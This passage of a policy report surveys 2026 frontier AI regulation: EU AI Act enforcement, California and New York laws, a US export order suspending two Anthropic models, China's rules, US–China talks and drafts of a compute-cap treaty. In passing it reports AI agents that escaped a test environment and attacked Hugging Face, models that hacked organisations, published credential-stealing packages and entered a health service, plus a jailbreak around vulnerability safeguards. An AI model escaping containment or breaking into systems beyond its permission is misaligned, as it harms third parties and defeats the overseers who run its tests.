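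These developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model. They must test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and they must protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers they must address, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. All developers of general-purpose models, including less capable ones, must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. None of these duties limits how large or capable a model may be.

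The maximum fine for a model developer is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. If it thought it had a one-in-four chance of paying, that fine would deter only breaches worth less than €150 million to it. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, and losing European customers could cost the company much more than the fine.

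A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies and others, explains how to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse have to show this another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign at all, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Its refusal suggests that the code calls for more than at least one developer wanted to do, but Meta still has to comply with the Act.

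### The first months of enforcement

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year and depended on companies' goodwill in the meantime. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, while Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that such access would become mandatory from August where necessary.

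The Commission's AI Office used its new powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

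Mondaq reports that another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. This suggests that many developers did little to meet the duty while nobody could punish them. Some may have had a valid excuse, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In September a spokesman warned that the Commission could "in extreme cases" "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies to its requests for information, including some from China, Arab48 reported. Such a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, and it is several steps short of a fine.

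The AI Office also has a small staff for enforcement. Before enforcement began, 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The office has since added 38 people to oversee compliance. A report by the research group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

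### One reported incident and one unreported

An attack in July 2026 tested the duty to report. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Commission officials said that OpenAI had told them before it told the public, and that Anthropic had done the same when its Claude models hacked three organisations during tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The officials' account is more direct, since OpenAI would have contacted them.

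It's not clear that the law required OpenAI to report the attack. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that a "serious incident" under the Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The attack did no physical damage, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts.

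The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the main attacker was an internal OpenAI model that the company never meant to release. But the agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public during the incident. LawAI thinks Sol's role probably brought the whole incident under the Act. An attack that involved only unreleased models might not have been covered.

OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded the software package registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. Officials described the July briefings as voluntary, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The prospect of fines a few days later may have encouraged both companies to give the briefings, but OpenAI's duty to report was unclear, so it could largely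 choose what to disclose.

### Delays to the Act

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That November the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, and legislators reached a political agreement on it in May 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

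The Omnibus left the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models in place. European industry won a long delay for companies that use AI in sensitive areas, but none for those that build the largest models. The Trump administration has also attacked EU rules on technology. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened the EU with serious consequences. The AI Office will have to consider that threat before it fines an American developer.

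### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence promise to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.

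The convention's obligations apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each government chooses between applying them and taking "other appropriate measures". The treaty leaves out national defence, lets governments exempt national security work and mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use. It sets no compute threshold and no fines. The main check is that governments report on their progress to a conference of the parties.

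The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The United States signed under President Biden, but a signature alone doesn't commit it to carry out the treaty. China took no part in the negotiations. Even if every signatory ratified, the convention seems unlikely to change how frontier developers behave, because the EU's AI Act already requires more and the US government could choose its own measures to satisfy the treaty's rules on private companies.

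### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protects employees who report dangers, and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

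The Hugging Face attack exposed a weakness in California's SB 53. State officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Under the law, a developer that loses control of a model must report it only if somebody dies or is injured. Another category covers catastrophic risks, but only once they have led to 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A developer therefore doesn't have to report that its agents broke into another company. When a report is required, a "short and plain" description of the incident is enough, according to LawAI. The state has since ordered officials to recommend a broader definition that would cover an attack like this one.

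Federal politicians have tried several times to preempt, or override, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order cannot repeal them.

By 2026 the developers were proposing federal rules of their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal described the preemption of state laws in much more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the federal rules would need. If Congress passed the proposal as written, state laws could lapse before anything replaced them.

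Anthropic's position is less consistent. Its June 2026 framework would override state law only on the specific safety functions that a strong federal law covered. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, argues that a draft bill the company shared with Congress would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

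### China's binding rules and its guidance

China's rules let officials check a model before the public can use it. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of test questions and refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it is supposed to reject.

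These rules seem to have changed what companies did. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after regulators approved it. Baidu may have needed some of that time to improve the product, but it could not legally have skipped the approval. However, the Interim Measures are mostly about content that the government considers illegal or politically harmful. They exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the Chinese public, so they don't limit training compute or what a developer does with a model internally.

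The dangers a frontier AI treaty would address appear mainly in a separate document, China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Its second version, from September 2025, covered loss of human control and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 is also guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Beijing could probably make parts of it binding more easily than Washington could impose similar rules, because China already has a regulator that can block a release.

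| Law | Main duty on developers | Penalty | Can officials keep a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes, in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Publish and follow a safety framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
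| China's Interim Measures | Pass a security assessment before public release | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | Yes, in mainland China |

### The order to suspend two Anthropic models

The United States has no general law for approving AI models, but in June 2026 a Commerce Department order took two of the world's most capable models off the market in a day. The department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic, which had launched Fable 5 earlier that week, shut off both models for every customer, probably because it had no quick way to tell who was a foreign national. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

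The Commerce Department used export control law, which until then had mainly covered the chips and tools behind AI. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that officials can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. Under this letter, giving any foreign person access counted as an export, even if that person worked for Anthropic. By the end of June the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners.

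Anthropic said the government had given no details of its security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards against using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. It disagreed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders*, but it obeyed at once. Two days earlier, Amodei had called for the government to have legal power to block dangerous models, though Anthropic said this order did not follow the principles of fair and fact-based regulation.

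This is clearer evidence of constraint than anything in the record of company pledges. Anthropic had just released the product and wanted to keep selling it, but stopped because the government told it to. No international agreement was involved. The episode shows that the US government can act very quickly against a developer, so doubts about an American signature on a treaty are more about will than power. But the order restricted who could use the models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. To enforce a compute cap, a government would need to know what was happening inside a company's data centres.

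The US government has asked AI developers to disclose incidents without passing a law that requires it. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose such incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Soon afterwards, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

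### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei wants the law to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up. He was worried by the Hugging Face attack and by signs that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors. First, developers would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government support to do this, because agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. Third, those countries' governments would try to coordinate with China.

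In October, without waiting for others to act, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Its other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest tier need its approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators and can end their access, two weaknesses that a law could remove.

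In November, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a "speed limit" to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work. If each model took 90 days to build with the help of the last, a 14-day wait would slow the cycle by about 13 per cent and a 90-day wait would halve its speed. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

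Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Amodei called this a substantial sacrifice in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A speed limit on AI development would be hard to check from outside. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that Amodei's precedent is SALT, the Cold War talks that capped missile numbers. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Embedded evaluators could help, at least in companies that let them in.

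### Do companies write the rules that bind them?

The economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Critics such as Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, say the same of Amodei's proposals. Le Pogam argues that regulation designed for developers that can afford many lawyers lets established companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. State laws partly address this by exempting smaller developers, but a newcomer would still have to comply once it grew large enough to compete.

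There is good evidence that companies influence what legislators require of them. California's SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and which relies mainly on disclosure. New York's law also lost its strongest provision before it took effect.

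Companies can also limit a law's effect through the way they comply with it. According to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, separate from its own safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complains that this framework has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Because a company can be penalized for breaking its framework, it has a good reason to promise less in it. Downs and colleagues found that governments accept stronger penalties along with deeper commitments, but under SB 53 the company chooses the depth of the commitments it can be penalized for breaking.

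Stigler's argument doesn't explain the June order or the Chinese approvals, where officials made decisions that companies had to accept. It only partly explains what happened in Europe, where the rules for frontier models took effect on time despite requests for a pause. The laws have changed developers' conduct most where officials decide whether the public can use a model, and least where developers judge for themselves what counts as an adequate safeguard or a serious incident. The AI Office has powers in both situations, but so far it has mainly asked companies for information.

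## What the United States, China and the summits have agreed

National laws apply only to companies that operate in each government's market, so a worldwide limit on frontier AI would also need governments to bind one another. Since 2023, dozens of countries have signed declarations at a series of AI summits. In 2026, the United States and China started separate talks, which have produced a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions.

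### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again, but set no limit on any developer. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, which gives governments a shared account of the evidence. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, excluding China, agreed with several companies that governments should help test new models before release.

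At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out shared thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe. This was probably the most demanding promise of the summit series, because outsiders could check a government's conduct against a threshold. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign, and its reasons are unclear.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government instead complained that the statement gave too little practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

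All three countries endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which relied on voluntary initiatives. At the summit, the head of the American delegation said the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI.

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, which required little of them. China did not sign the one in which signatories promised thresholds. Weak requirements did not always secure a signature, though, as the United States refused the similarly undemanding Paris statement three weeks into a new presidency.

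### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The Biden administration held its only round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their summaries of the meeting.

Trump raised the subject with Xi again when he visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They did not formalise it at the time, as The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* points out.

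The dialogue began as part of trade negotiations led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. They set it up and held the first session between 20 and 23 September, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent told reporters that the United States had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

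Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September both governments published lists of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", to hold the next exchange in November, and to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, is nearly identical. Under either text, the two governments have to talk at least once more and open the channel, but they don't have to warn each other of anything, regulate a developer or limit a model.

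Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways to keep human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested discussing AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China's public summary did not list testing or any other specific subject.

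It is unclear whether the November round took place. The September texts did not specify a day, and The Korea Times took them to mean the leaders' meeting in November. By 17 November the governments had still not announced a separate date. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News, then reported that they had chosen 27 November.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump announced separately that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

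The Chinese account of Shenzhen is much less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions or joint guardrails.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence Dialogue"; Trump said Xi seemed to like the term | "AI Dialogue"; the foreign ministry said it respected the American wording |
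| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Topics | Risks and benefits; Bessent added pre-release testing and human judgement | Risks and benefits |
| Military decisions | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved | Xi said that AI must stay under human control |
| New safeguards | "Joint guardrails" | More communication and coordination |

If one government takes the channel to cover "super intelligence" incidents and the other takes it to cover "AI" incidents, the difference in name could later lead them to disagree about which systems it applies to.

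### How the incident channel would work

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public texts don't specify who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

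The American and Chinese plan for AI is not yet as detailed as the June 1963 agreement to set up a hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union. An annex to that agreement listed the cable route and the teleprinters each side would supply. The AI plan also doesn't yet require either country to report incidents to the other. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such duty until 1971, when a separate agreement required them to notify each other at once of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

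A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Without a duty to report, each government will decide case by case whether a warning is worth sending. Suppose an American model escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's computers. The chance that Beijing takes this for an attack and retaliates might be 5 per cent without a warning and 1 per cent with one. If retaliation would do the United States 100 units of harm, the warning reduces the expected harm by 4 units, and Washington should send it unless admitting the failure would do more harm than that. If the model escaped but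 touched nothing in China, Beijing would probably never notice, so a warning would do little except reveal a weakness in an American laboratory.

The channel would therefore mostly carry warnings that governments already wanted to send. It could still prevent a war, but it would do little to make either country share the failures that the other could learn most from. It would also leave out other countries. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, and the September texts would not have required either country to tell Australia.

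Washington can also share only what companies report to it. California's 15-day reporting deadline is far too long for a crisis, and no federal law backs the White House's demand for immediate disclosure. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the plan lacked private-sector involvement and doubted it would do much to reduce competition.

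### Humans in military decisions

The Shenzhen understanding sounds like the most substantial of the three results, but nobody has published it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included it in a written statement after the talks. The Lima agreement of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but it appeared in both governments' records. China would find the Shenzhen promise much easier to deny, because only an American official has described it.

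Bessent's description also leaves the agreement's scope unclear. He referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A rule about any military decision would affect weapons that already fire automatically, such as the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, while a rule about major actions would change very little, since neither country is likely to let a computer start a war.

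"Involved" is also vague, because an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a model's advice is involved in every strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. Liao warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions must stay with humans.

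Interpreted loosely, the understanding requires almost nothing new, because the Pentagon's own rules have required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012. A strict interpretation would constrain the Pentagon more, and its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons suggests that it would resist one. Outsiders would struggle to verify compliance with either version, because they can see a missile launch but not who approved it.

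### Rejecting limits, from both sides

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development. Before the September summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Beijing talks more about safety than Trump does, but it has objected to measures that could stop Chinese developers from catching up. If Trump's account is right, the two governments share a policy of not slowing development.

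In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He announced the joint guardrails a day later. The two statements are compatible if he objects only to rules made by large groups of countries and would accept an agreement he negotiated with Xi alone. China's foreign ministry publicly calls for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, although Beijing has been willing to bargain with Washington first.

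Britain is attempting a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would negotiate during its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
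2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about them.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Burnham wants leaders to sign the compact at the following summit, in November 2027, according to the Associated Press (2026).

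The first two guardrails overlap with what Washington and Beijing have already agreed to discuss. The third would require more of them, because it would let outsiders judge American and Chinese companies. It may also be the hardest for Trump to accept, since he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

The G20 has long used cooperative language on AI. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no mention of a race or rivalry in their passages on AI. Turobov argues that cooperative language narrows what governments can later do and gives them something to build on when tensions ease. But the United States introduced its chip controls against China during those years, so the documents mainly show that diplomats can avoid mentioning a rivalry. The G20's AI principles,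 from 2019, are also non-binding.

G20 declarations normally need every member's consent, which would give Trump a veto over the compact's wording. But members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 while the United States boycotted the summit, so Burnham could try to go ahead without him. That would leave out the government with the most control over frontier developers. Britain has some influence of its own, because Google DeepMind is based in London and the British AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American equivalent.

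### Two readings of the same record

A realist can explain everything the two powers have accepted. Talks require little of either government, neither has to use the channel, and both armed forces can keep their weapons if the Shenzhen understanding covers only major operations. Where their interests conflict, neither has given anything up. The American rule on rented chips took effect on the day Trump met Xi, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

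Trump still talked of a race at the press conference where he announced the guardrails. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said, according to the Global Times article *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage.

China may also gain from slow talks. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, said Xi aimed to "keep dragging things out and keep talking" at the year's summits, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Kuo was mainly discussing trade and Taiwan, but the same tactic would suit a country that expects its AI chips to improve.

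Institutionalists would also expect an agreement to begin this way, with channels for information first and deeper limits later. The 2026 talks have already gone further than the Geneva round, which led to no second meeting. Other contacts have survived a serious quarrel over technology. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, just as the chip rule came into force, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). China cancelled meetings in the same series in August 2022 because the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. But Taiwan matters far more to Beijing than rented chips, so the comparison may make the new arrangements look more durable than they are.

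Progress on written agreements has been slower. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". By early December they had not finished it, partly because of disagreements within the American administration.

The hotline is institutionalists' best historical example. Washington and Moscow agreed on it in June 1963, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than seven weeks later, and limited their missiles in 1972. But the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments and probably led to both the hotline and the test ban. By 1972 the Soviet arsenal had also nearly caught up with the American one, so realists can explain the missile limits by the balance of power.

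The realist explanation is simpler so far, because neither power appears from the record to have given up anything it wanted. This is only weak evidence against institutionalists, whose main prediction is about what happens next. Realists also have some difficulty explaining Trump's shift between September and November, since the balance of power had barely moved. But American voters had turned against data centres, and a series of technical outages had embarrassed the White House. If the guardrails turn out to be real, domestic politics may explain them better than either school does.

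### Events that would separate the readings

The incident channel could provide the first evidence. If Washington warned Beijing about a failure that Beijing had not noticed and that could not have harmed it, the warning would be hard to explain as self-interest. Realists would expect alerts only when an incident had affected the other country or was about to. An agreed reporting threshold would also support the institutionalists, particularly if it covered failures inside a laboratory.

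The content of the joint guardrails would be stronger evidence of whether agreements constrain developers. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an essay for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The agreement would constrain a developer if it required tests that delayed an American model the developer was ready to sell, but not if it only repeated the White House Accord's promises.

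A dispute between the United States and China would show how much both governments value their AI talks. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the same two officials lead both the trade and AI negotiations. Institutionalists would gain some support if the AI dialogue continued after the truce collapsed. If Beijing suspended the dialogue to punish Washington for chip controls, realists could argue that it had always been a bargaining tool.

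On military use, the United States and China could define which actions count as "major" and then cancel or redesign a weapon to comply. The clearest sign that the Manchester Compact constrains developers would be an American or Chinese signature on its third guardrail, with named experts who can enter a company and publish their findings. If the incident channel still has no reporting threshold when the G20 meets in November 2027, institutionalists will find it much harder to argue that deeper limits are coming, because AI developers may have released several generations of models by then.

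Both schools expect governments to reach agreements after a major AI accident, so an agreement at that point would do little to show which school is right. Observers would have to look at how governments reached it. The earlier talks would have made a difference if negotiators used definitions and contacts from the dialogue to finish in weeks. If Trump and Xi settled it by telephone and ignored the dialogue, they probably could have done so without any of the 2026 agreements.

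## Whether a treaty limiting training compute could be verified, enforced and kept

Neither the summits nor the talks between Washington and Beijing have set a limit on the size of a training run, partly because neither government knows how it would check the other. The technical paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, because China might carry on. Developers want help with the same problem. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

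### Two drafts

One of the most detailed drafts, by Scher and colleagues, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, by prohibiting any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, even if the developer were French or Indian. Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need no permission. Post-training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

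These limits are very low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and Belfield estimates that GPT-4 used about 20 times that much. Companies could keep selling their existing models, but they could not train another at that scale.

The draft would also require each government, within 120 days, to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared site open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size, running efficiently, would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Governments would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and would count broken ones as working until inspectors had seen them destroyed.

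The treaty would also ban some research, mainly work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, so a capability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would then take 10<sup>22</sup>, which anybody could reach in a week on chips the treaty doesn't restrict. A cap on compute with no limit on research would therefore become outdated within a few years.

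The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that acts only when both agree. A technical body under the council would do the daily work, and its director could tighten the thresholds for 30 days in an emergency.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty, under which a developer could train above a compute threshold as long as it passed audits of its models, information security and internal governance. A network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. But the institutes would often have to decide on ambiguous evidence. Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, and Anthropic found that passing a test of dangerous knowledge doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Many cases would therefore depend on who had the burden of proof. Institutes would rarely order a pause if they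 had to prove danger, and developers might rarely finish a model if they had to prove it was safe.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require the United States to give up much more than the conditional treaty would. They admit that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", and it would let a Chinese inspector block an American training run. Under the conditional treaty, American companies could stay ahead as long as their models passed, and Washington would give up only the final decision on whether they had. If each country's institute judged only its own developers, Washington might keep that decision too, but the treaty would then add little to domestic law.

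### Monitoring known chips

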